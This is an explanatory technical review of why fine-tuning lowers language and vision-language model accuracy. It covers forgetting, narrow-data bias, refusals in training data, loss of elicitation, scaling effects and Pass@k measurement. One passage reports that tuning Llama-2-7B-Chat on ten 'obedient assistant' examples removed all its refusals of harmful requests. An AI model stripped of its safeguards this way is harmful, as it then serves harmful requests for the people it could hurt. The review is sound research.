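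Medically trained models don't always outperform newer general models, even on medical questions. In *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the updated 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 69.7% on the medical parts of MMLU, about the same as its predecessor. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model of similar size, scored 78.3%.

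## Finding the cause of a loss

A developer who finds that tuning lowered a model's accuracy needs to know why, because a better prompt can fix some losses and only retraining can fix others. Researchers have proposed four causes. The new training may overwrite the old ability, the model may pick up the biases of a narrow dataset, refusals in the data may teach it not to answer, or the ability may survive while ordinary prompts no longer elicit it. More than one cause can apply to the same model. For instance, a narrow dataset can leave an ability intact and change only how the model answers.

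### New training overwrites old ability

Training moves the weights $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data fastest. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of that loss, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and let $\eta$ be the step size. After one step the weights are $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. For a small step, the loss on an old task becomes approximately

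$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on the new data also helps the old task. If it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and training on the new data raises the old loss.

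A model with two weights might have gradients $g_{\text{old}} = (3, 1)$ on the old task and $g_{\text{new}} = (-2, 1)$ on the new one, with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$. The dot product of the gradients is $-6 + 1 = -5$, so a step on the new task raises the old loss by 0.05 and lowers the new loss by $0.01 \times (4 + 1) = 0.05$. Lowering the second weight helps both tasks, but raising the first helps only the new one, and the old task is more sensitive to the first weight. Gradient projection reduces the harm to the old task by removing the conflicting part of the step.

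If the model has already learned the old task as well as it can, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. The damage then comes from the next term, which the formula omits: $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H g_{\text{new}}$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the old loss. This term can't be negative at a minimum of the old loss, so a step can only raise that loss or leave it unchanged.

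*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the conflict in a model trained from scratch on invented biographies. The model learned facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then how to answer questions about them. When the researchers trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At the start of this training, the gradients for the old and new data pointed in opposite directions.

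But the model still contained the facts. The researchers took saved checkpoints, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for the checkpoint from step 150 and to 96% for the one from the end of training. The gradients did conflict, but nearly all the damage was to how the model answered.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a fact can disappear from a model's answers without disappearing from its weights. For a single layer, the dot product of the gradients for two facts $a$ and $b$ splits into two overlaps:

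$$g_a \cdot g_b = (k_a \cdot k_b)\,(\delta_a \cdot \delta_b)$$

Here $k$ is the layer's input when the model looks up a fact, and $\delta$ is the error signal at the layer's output. Questions with the same wording produce similar inputs, so a training step on one new fact also moves the layer's output for every old fact with that wording. If the inputs share a part of size $\alpha$, and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal on the new facts, all the old outputs move at roughly the same velocity, $-\alpha\bar\delta$.

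This shared shift favours the kinds of answer found in the new data and hides the old ones, but it hardly changes the differences between the old facts. Each fact also drifts separately and much more slowly, and that drift does lasting harm.

Palit and colleagues tested the account on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by training it on documents about invented people. Its recall of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as it learned the new ones, although the old facts never appeared in the training data. Recall then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing one direction from the change training made to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is strong evidence that most of the apparent forgetting was reversible, though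 only for one small model and for simple facts.

Restoring some of the original weights is a less precise version of the same test. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 factual questions and then restored the weights that had changed most. They grouped the training questions by how often the base model already completed the fact correctly. The table gives percent accuracy on other questions about the same topics for three of the five groups.

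| Weights restored | Base model never right | Right 25–50% of the time | Right over 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 49.9 | 61.1 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Restoring 20% of the weights undid more than 90% of the total change, yet accuracy rose in every group. Most of the change was therefore useless or harmful. Training on facts the base model didn't know did the most damage, and more of it made things worse, since 1,920 such questions left accuracy 8.9 points lower than 240 did. (The paper's headline figure of 14% also switches to a different group of questions.)

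A recovery like this shows that the weight changes did harm, but it doesn't show whether they erased knowledge or introduced a bad habit, because restoring the old weights would fix either problem.

### The model learns the biases of a narrow dataset

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 on increasing amounts of TÜLU-V2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 instruction examples. As the data grew, scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, rose at first and then fell.

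The pilot study tested two common explanations on the 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering out low-quality examples did not stop the fall. Mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text did not stop it either, though it should have helped if the model was forgetting what it learned in pretraining.

They then split the data into ten parts, trained on nine in sequence and held out the tenth. After each part, they divided the fall in loss on the training examples by the fall on the held-out ones. This ratio rose from about 1 to nearly 20, and late improvements came mostly from rare words and symbols. By then the model was mainly learning details of the training set that didn't carry over to new instructions. The final figure somewhat overstates the change, because the ratio rises sharply whenever the held-out loss levels off.

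Their remedy is to split the data at random into four parts, tune a copy of the base model on each, and average the four sets of weights. The table gives some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Version | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.0 | 39.4 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary tuning | 49.7 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 17.7 |
| Ordinary tuning with pretraining text | 49.5 | 43.1 | 18.3 | 15.2 |
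| Average of models tuned on all the data | 50.2 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| Split and merge | 50.4 | 44.5 | 20.6 | 18.3 |

Ordinary tuning beat the base model on all nine benchmarks in the study, so what Fu and colleagues call an alignment tax is here a drop from a peak score. Losses were clearer with two other base models, Mistral-7B and Baichuan-2-7B, where ordinary tuning left eight of 18 scores below the base model's, by at most 2.2 points. Split-and-merge raised six of those eight above the base model's score and brought the other two within half a point of it.

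The cause is less clear from this result. Fu and colleagues argue that the four copies learn different biases, which averaging dilutes. On MMLU, each copy made some errors that the others didn't, and the merged model got most of those questions right. But a random split gives every copy the same mixture of sources, so a bias that runs through the whole dataset should survive the merge. Averaging probably removes accidental errors instead. Each copy also trained on only a quarter of the data, so it presumably moved less far from the base model. If overwriting causes the loss, that should help too. Fu and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which nearly eliminated text losses in Tu and colleagues' VLMs, so full training might have caused more forgetting.

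Changing the data is a more direct test. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, looked for pretraining text, such as code and scientific papers, that was rare in the instruction data. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, rewrote this text as questions and answers. Adding these to the instruction data raised average scores by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia.

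Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider coverage, and they controlled for dataset size and for copying from the larger model. But some of the gain looks like better formatting, because both models still scored below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options. OLMo rose from 17.7% to 24.8% and MAP-Neo from 12.1% to 19.2%.

The best evidence for this cause comes from VLMs. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting, answering questions about pathology images, reading text and telling the time. Updating the whole language model lowered the average score on eight unrelated benchmarks by 23 points.

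Researchers tested how training a model to count affected its captions of ordinary pictures by measuring how much probability it gave to number words. This probability rose as scores on other benchmarks fell, with a correlation of 0.84 across training steps and methods. One tuned model began a caption with "There are 2 photos in the photo". When the researchers updated only the attention layers, the model still learned to count, but number words stayed rare and the other scores barely changed. Some of the lost accuracy also returned when the model was then trained on a different skill, which suggests that learning to count had not erased the underlying abilities.

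This fits Palit and colleagues' account, in which a model stops producing old facts when the new answers all come from one small part of the vocabulary. Short-answer VQA data may affect conversation in a similar way.

### Refusals in the training data

Many instruction datasets contain refusals to answer. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) call these replies "alignment" and argue that they make a model worse at reasoning. They tuned Llama-2-7B twice with the same settings, on conversations from their own chat app combined with a public dataset. For one run, they removed the refusals and similar uninformative answers.

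| Test | Base model | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without | Gain from removal (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 8.1% |
| BBH | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 4.1% |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 33.3% |
| DROP | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 | 24.3% |

The paper's claim that refusals worsen performance by 4 to 33% comes from the last column, which divides each difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives losses of 4 to 25%. The differences range from 1.4 to 5.5 points. The 33% figure reflects a difference of five problems on HumanEval, which has only 164.

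The bigger weakness is that the researchers did not compare their filter, which removed about a third of the dataset, with removing a random third. Fu and colleagues found that scores can fall as instruction data grows, so a smaller dataset might have helped whichever examples were removed. The researchers also appear to have trained each version only once.

Refusals can't explain all of the loss, because without them the tuned model still scored 3.5 points below the base model on DROP and 1.8 points below on HumanEval. On DROP, filtering recovered about 60% of the loss.

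Bekbayev and colleagues don't report how often either model refused a benchmark question, which would have been the simplest way to check whether refusals directly lowered the scores. If they did, the saved replies should contain refusals. Otherwise, refusals must have lowered the scores indirectly, or something else did.

A few examples can change how often a model refuses. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient assistant, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. A developer therefore needs to count refusals in the tuned model's replies, because their share of the training data is a poor guide to how often the model will refuse. This matters in medicine, where MedGemma's free-text replies often gave no clear diagnosis.

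### The ability survives but prompts no longer elicit it

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a lower score after tuning should usually reflect how the model expresses its knowledge, not a loss of knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis lacks precise definitions of terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Critics have also shown that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training, which is hard to explain as a change of style alone.

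Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Lower-ranked tokens were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In the paper's example, the name of a dog breed and the facts about its size were all the base model's first choices.

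They then tried to get the same behaviour without tuning, using a method called URIAL that puts general instructions and three carefully written sample answers before every request. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

The token analysis is weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. The base model predicts each token from the chat model's preceding words, so the analysis doesn't test whether it could reach the right answer on its own. Most words in fluent text are also easy to predict. An answer can depend on one token, such as "yes" or "no", so a model could agree with its base version on 92% of tokens and still get many more questions wrong. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of a reply, where a short answer to a medical question would be.

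Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, asked whether instruction tuning teaches knowledge or only aligns behaviour with what the model already knows. They tested each base model on multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, and used the results to build three training sets of equal size:

- "Known" has questions the base model got right, with the correct answers.
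- "New" has questions it got wrong, with the correct answers.
- "Own errors" has the questions from "New", with the base model's own wrong answers.

Each set also included an equal amount of general instruction data. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on medical questions from MedMCQA. The MMLU columns cover only medical subjects.

| Model | MedMCQA: known / new / own errors | MMLU medicine: known / new / own errors |
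|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 40.2 / 28.5 / 37.0 | 39.8 / 37.3 / 41.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40.8 / 36.1 / 34.4 | 55.4 / 35.1 / 52.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 48.0 / 42.5 / 46.0 | 65.4 / 61.4 / 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 / 34.7 / 35.0 | 58.2 / 41.8 / 51.8 |

Training on wrong answers gave better results than training on correct ones in seven of these eight comparisons. Ren and colleagues conclude that tuning works by connecting requests to knowledge the model already has, and that training it on facts that conflict with that knowledge damages the model.

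Part of the damage may come from how Ren and colleagues built the "New" set. The base model gets every question in it wrong, so training always pushes the model away from its first choice. The model could lower its loss just by learning to avoid the option it would otherwise pick, which would make it miss questions it knows. Ordinary medical data mixes known and unknown facts, and in Ren and colleagues' experiments a mixture of "New" and "Own errors" usually did best. But Ye and colleagues later used questions with open answers, where there are no options to avoid, and training on unknown facts still did the most harm.

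When Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 add the missing facts to each "New" training question, average accuracy over three models and all the test sets rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. With the facts supplied, the model could practise answering without having to absorb them. This is useful to anyone writing clinical training data, although it leaves the model dependent on someone supplying the facts.

The most detailed recent test is *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compares six base models with their tuned versions on two judgements. For each, Laubrock trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations and compared the probe's predictions with the model's answers.

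Tuning had opposite effects on the two judgements. The probes did well at telling whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, but the models' answers did not, and tuning made the answers worse on average. The probes had perfect or near-perfect scores in every model when judging whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Germany". Several base models still answered badly on these statements, and tuning fixed their answers. So tuning can either damage or improve a model's ability to turn its internal information into an answer.

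A follow-up experiment shows that training data can easily reverse that step. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers on chat messages became reversed.

A simple classifier based on word sequences also separated the human and AI texts well, so a probe's success shows that the information is present but not that the model used it. Similarly, in LLaVA's image classification, a probe recovered far more than the model's written answers did. It is more useful to compare the same probe's results on a model before and after tuning.

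Some losses have causes other than how the model expresses its answers. A problem with answer format should affect most subjects about equally, but Harmon and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B got 16.5% of questions about culture wrong that the base model had got right, compared with 5.4% of common-sense questions. The tests differ in other ways too, but such a wide gap suggests that some facts became harder to retrieve than others.

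### Matching causes to tests

The easiest test is to read the saved replies and count refusals and unreadable answers. The next easiest is to add a few worked examples to the prompt. Probing the model or partly restoring its weights requires access to its internals, and changing the training data requires retraining the model.

Among Jeong and colleagues' medical models, BioMedGPT-LM-7B did much better on clinical notes under letter-only scoring, which suggests a problem of expression. BioMistral-7B's losses remained under both letter-only scoring and worked examples, so overwriting is a more likely cause there. The next step would be to run a probe on both versions of the model.

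The table gives the result that each cause predicts.

| Cause | Few-shot prompts | Probe, before and after tuning | Partial return to old weights | Changed training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten ability | Little or no recovery | Less information after tuning | Recovery | Mixing in old-task data prevents the loss |
| Bias from narrow data | Partial recovery, if the examples break the habit | Little change | Recovery, with some loss of the new skill | Broader data of the same size prevents the loss |
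| Refusals | Recovery, if the examples show direct answers | Little change | Fewer refusals, including of harmful requests | Removing refusals helps, and removing as many random examples doesn't |
| Ability no longer elicited | Large recovery | Little change | Recovery | A few examples in the tested format restore the score, even on facts they don't contain |

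## Judging whether a result holds for larger models

Many experiments on the alignment tax use models of about 7 or 13 billion parameters, because larger ones are expensive to train. Their results apply to larger models only if the tax stays roughly the same as models grow. Early experiments suggested that the tax shrinks with size and even turns into a gain. More recent comparisons are less consistent, and the one with the widest range of sizes has serious problems.

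### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Askell and colleagues reported in 2021 that mild interventions, such as a prompt, did not harm large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more extensive intervention. They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then used them to tune each language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

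The paper compares the tuned and untuned models on MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two sets of ARC science questions, and TriviaQA. Below about 10 billion parameters, tuning lowered the average score. At 13 and 52 billion, it raised the average when the prompt had no examples and made little difference when it had some. TriviaQA was the only test on which tuning did not help the large models. The scores appear only in plots, so the size of each gain is approximate.

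Coding results followed the same pattern. The researchers took models already trained on Python code, tuned them on ordinary conversation and tested them on HumanEval. The small models got worse and the large ones slightly better. But a prompt containing a few sample conversations raised the untuned 52-billion-parameter model's score by more than tuning did. Some of the large models' gain may therefore come from making the request clearer.

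The small models were also at a disadvantage because crowdworkers had mostly judged replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text like that of a small model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and also found training less stable at small sizes. Collecting separate feedback for each size would show how much of the trend comes from size itself.

InstructGPT, from the same year, is a counterexample: it was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model, but its plain PPO version lost accuracy on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models improved. The training method evidently mattered as well as the size.

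### Eight pairs on clinical calculations

Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. They used only models with public weights because they needed the base versions. One of their tests was MedCalc, which has over 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, such as risk scores and drug doses.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved in at least one of 20 attempts (Pass@20). The first three columns of numbers are for prompts without examples. The rows run from the smallest model to the largest.

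| Model | Base | Tuned | Tax | Tax with one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.69 | 30.37 | 12.3 | −5.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.89 | 39.26 | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.08 | 28.94 | 33.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.05 | 56.83 | −4.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.11 | 60.17 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.67 | 44.89 | 6.8 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.99 | 65.81 | −2.8 | 4.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.22 | 70.11 | 6.1 | 14.6 |

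With no examples in the prompt, the base version leads in six of the eight pairs, and the largest losses are in small models. With one example, it leads in seven, and two of the three largest losses are in Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2. So even on a single test, the apparent effect of model size depends on the prompt.

### What Pass@20 measures

If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

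$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, so its Pass@20 is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Suppose the tuned version always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, so its Pass@20 is 70%. The base model is 18 points ahead on Pass@20, but a clinician who asks once gets a correct answer 10% of the time from the base model and 70% of the time from the tuned one.

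The published scores can't rule out something like this. Kimi-K2's base version solved 76% of the questions at least once in 20 attempts. The share of its individual answers that were correct could be anywhere between about 4%, if it solved each of those questions only once, and 76%, if it solved them every time. Pass@20 is a reasonable way to look for an ability that a model rarely shows, and it is useful in practice when software can pick out the correct attempt, but a clinician using a model for a calculation usually has no such check.

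The researchers also generated the 20 attempts differently for the two versions. For the base models, they began each attempt with a different first token, chosen from the most likely ones, and then always took the most likely next token. The different first tokens guarantee some variety. For the tuned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling, so here the power is 20. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to $1.5^{20}$, and the model picks the second about once in 3,300. Twenty attempts at this temperature will often give nearly the same answer.

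Variety helps most when few answers are possible. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, such as a stroke-risk score from 0 to 9. A model that guessed evenly among ten values would have an 88% chance of getting the right one within 20 attempts. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, solved 93% of the diagnosis questions but only 5% of the date questions, so its diagnosis result looks more like luck than skill.

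The category scores for the larger models also suggest that lucky hits contribute to the base models' lead. Without examples, Kimi-K2's base version led by 16.3 points on risk, severity and diagnosis combined, but by only 0.3 on laboratory values, physical measurements, dates and doses. For Llama3-70B, the leads were 15.0 and 2.1 points. Lucky hits may not explain the whole lead, because with one example in the prompt Kimi-K2's base version also led by 5.5 points on the second group. Sampling both versions in the same way and reporting single-attempt accuracy would show whether they do. Munjal and colleagues leave identical sampling to future work, since they wanted to know whether a base model with a good sampling method could compete with a tuned one.

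Tuned models tend to give less varied answers than base models, even with matched sampling. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and counted groups of similar answers. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 groups per question and the tuned version 3.6. Tuned models from two other families, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, averaged 7.3 and 7.9. The largest tuned model varied least, but it also came from a different developer, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

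Other studies disagree about what happens as the number of attempts grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the correct solutions of models trained by reinforcement learning were already present in their base models, which could also solve some problems that the trained versions could not. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead for up to 16 attempts, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. Bai and colleagues tested up to 100 attempts on HumanEval, and the tuned version of their 52-billion-parameter model led throughout. They chose the best sampling settings for each version separately, which is a fairer design than the one used on MedCalc.

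### Repeated results in the MedCalc tables

Some of the MedCalc scores are probably wrong. When tested without examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. Two models from different developers would almost never match so closely.

Both scores are also suspiciously high. The base version of Llama3-3B beats that of Llama3-70B by 10 points. Adding one example to the prompt lowers the two suspect scores by about 16 points but raises the scores of the other six base models. The simplest explanation is that both rows contain results from some other model or test. The two largest losses in the table, 22.6 and 33.1 points, depend on these rows.

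A second repetition affects one of the exceptions. In every category, the base results for Qwen3-8B without examples match those for Qwen3-0.6B with one example. At least one set must be wrong. If the Qwen3-8B results are wrong, readers can't tell from the paper whether tuning helped that model on this test.

Without those three pairs, the base version leads in four of the remaining five. From the smallest model to the largest, the taxes are 12.3, 9.9, 6.8, −2.8 and 6.1 points. This apparent decline isn't reliable evidence that larger models have a smaller tax, because with one example, the three largest models in this group lost 19.1, 4.2 and 14.6 points, and Qwen3-14B lost 2.9.

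### The same models on mathematics

On two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school problems) and Math-500 (harder problems), the effect of model size again depends on the method. The table gives the tax in Pass@20 points, with answers marked by two programs, "Standard" and "Math-Verify".

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500, standard | Math-500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
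| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.7 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 14.5 | 3.2 | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | −5.2 | −7.4 | −38.2 | −30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.7 | −3.1 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.7 | −1.2 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 32.7 | 3.9 | −7.2 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.7 | 1.3 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.2 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The first column is not good evidence that tuning badly damages large models. The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 67.6% on these school problems, below the 84.8% scored by the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a thousandth of its size. But with eight examples in the prompt, Kimi-K2 scored 95.8%, so it can still do school mathematics.

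The answer format is a likely cause. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, and software repaired some malformed replies. The base models could write freely, and Qwen3-0.6B then extracted their answers. Munjal and colleagues suggest instead that tuned models depend more on examples to bring out their reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many of the tuned models' replies were unusable, but that count would be an easy way to compare the two explanations.

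The measured loss also depends on the marking program. On Math-500, changing the program removed the whole 12.4-point loss for Qwen3-8B and nearly all of the loss for Qwen3-14B. With Math-Verify, no model loses as much as one point.

The remaining results are close to the reverse of Anthropic's. On Math-500, tuning helped the 3-billion-parameter models most and made little difference to the largest. The training data may be one reason. Anthropic's crowdworkers held ordinary conversations, whereas developers of recent small models often include many worked mathematics problems. If so, the effect of size on the tax depends partly on what each developer trains the small models to do.

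### Forgetting within one model family

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of these differences. Harmon and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentage, corrected for guessing, of questions whose answers changed after instruction tuning. The last column is the first column divided by the share of questions that the base model answered correctly without guessing.

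| Size | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Tax | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | −2.0 | 17 |
| 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | −2.8 | 14 |
| 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | −0.9 | 11 |
| 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | −1.5 | 9 |

The larger models forgot less, especially as a share of their original knowledge. They also gained less, so the overall benefit of tuning did not grow with size. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming version of Qwen2.5, however, the tax shrank. It was 5.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 1.6 at 7 billion, 0.3 at 14 billion and 0.8 at 32 billion.

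The "culture" category for Qwen2.5 is an exception to the average, with the tax rising from 3.8 points in the smallest model to 12.2 in the largest. That category contains only two tasks, judging statements about sport and recommending films, but it counts as much towards the average as science and technology, which covers more than 20 subjects. Larger models may still lose particular kinds of knowledge, though two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

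The prompts probably make the tuned models look somewhat better than they are. On MMLU, which supplies most of the science and mathematics questions, the base models saw examples without written reasoning, while the tuned models could reason before answering.

The model family matters at least as much as size over this range. Llama 3.1 8B got wrong 10.8% of the questions that its base version had got right, more than even the smallest Qwen2.5. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base and chat models on specialist knowledge and found the clearest losses in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B lost less or sometimes improved. Earlier findings on size are also mixed. Harmon and colleagues cite one study in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and another in which much smaller pretrained models became more resistant to forgetting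 as their size increased.

A tax can also shrink on one measure without shrinking on accuracy. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) examined several sizes of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3. Its "alignment tax" is the amount by which tuning widens the gap in uncertainty between models and professional writers. That gap was smaller in larger models, but it measures how predictable text is, not whether an answer is right.

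### Vision-language and clinical models

Few studies measure the tax in VLMs across a range of sizes. The Qwen3-VL family includes several sizes, but of the smaller models, which have 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares only the 4-billion-parameter one with an updated text-only model. That VLM and the family's two larger models all scored lower than the updated text-only models on most language benchmarks, with no clear trend by size.

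*More Than Seeing* provides a cleaner comparison, between models pretrained with and without images. Their average scores on text were similar at every size tested, and any difference was small compared with the improvement from using a larger model. But this doesn't show what happens when a developer adds images to a finished chat model.

After preference tuning, LLaVA-RLHF's MMBench score rose slightly at 13 billion parameters and fell slightly at 7 billion. This hints that larger models may lose less accuracy, but two models can't establish a trend. The LLaVA and newer VLM results also don't support a general rule that stronger language models lose more accuracy.

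The best evidence for clinical text comes from the PaLM models. Instruction tuning raised their medical exam scores at all three sizes, up to 540 billion parameters, but the exam questions were multiple-choice and the models date from 2022.

### Testing for a trend

To find out whether size changes the tax, a researcher needs a base model and its tuned version at each of several sizes, all with the same tuning data and method. The quantity of interest is the difference between two taxes, which is harder to measure than either tax alone:

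$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{small}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{large}}^2}$$

Suppose a small model loses 3 points and a large one loses none, each with a standard error of 2.1. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of about 3, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to 9. The tax may shrink, stay the same or grow with model size. If a test needs 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point tax reliably, it needs about 2,000 to detect a 3-point change in the tax between sizes.

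Few hospitals could run that experiment, and they don't need to. A hospital that plans to use a 70-billion-parameter model can test that model on its own tasks, with one answer per question. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model can still help it choose which tasks to test first.

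## Training so that less accuracy is lost

Developers can try to reduce the alignment tax by changing the training data, the training process, or the trained model's weights, or by intervening while the model is in use. A model that learns less from training also tends to forget less, so developers need to measure both what the model gained and what it lost under each method.

### Adding text to visual training

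InstructGPT's developers mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning, and VLM developers similarly add text-only examples to training. In *VILA* (2023), an early case, training on images and captions alone cut the model's accuracy on text by more than 17%. Adding documents that alternate text and images reduced the drop to about 5%. The developers then added a million text-only instruction examples to supervised fine-tuning. The VLM's MMLU score matched that of a Llama 2 model tuned on the same text, and its scores on visual tests rose too. The developers suspect that the text improved instruction following, which visual tests also require.

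A lower learning rate, or freezing part of the language model, can also protect text ability. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) favours training on more text, because this reduced forgetting without limiting what the model learned about images.

Nobody has settled on the right amount of text-only data. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that both interprets and generates images, used 20% text-only data in its first two stages of training, 10% in the next two and 5% in the final instruction tuning. These are one developer's choices, and 5% may not be enough for another model.

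Leaving out text-only examples can also make a model reject text indiscriminately, even when it is helpful. Researchers noted this risk in *Words or Vision* (2025), where they trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B to cope with misleading text placed beside a picture.

### Choosing preference pairs that move the model less

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, describe BALIGN, a method for discarding risky pairs before DPO. It scores each pair on three things:

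- **Reference margin.** This is the starting model's average log-probability per token for the preferred answer, minus the same figure for the rejected one. If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the right answer and has little to learn. If it is large and negative, reversing the preference takes a big change to the weights.
- **Length difference.** When one answer is much longer, the pair may teach the model about length more than quality.
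- **Similarity.** This measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with general tasks such as maths and coding.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the margin risk is 0.75 times the margin if it is positive and 0.25 times its size if it is negative. A margin of 0.4 therefore scores 0.3, and −0.4 scores 0.1. BALIGN rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with a weight on similarity, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

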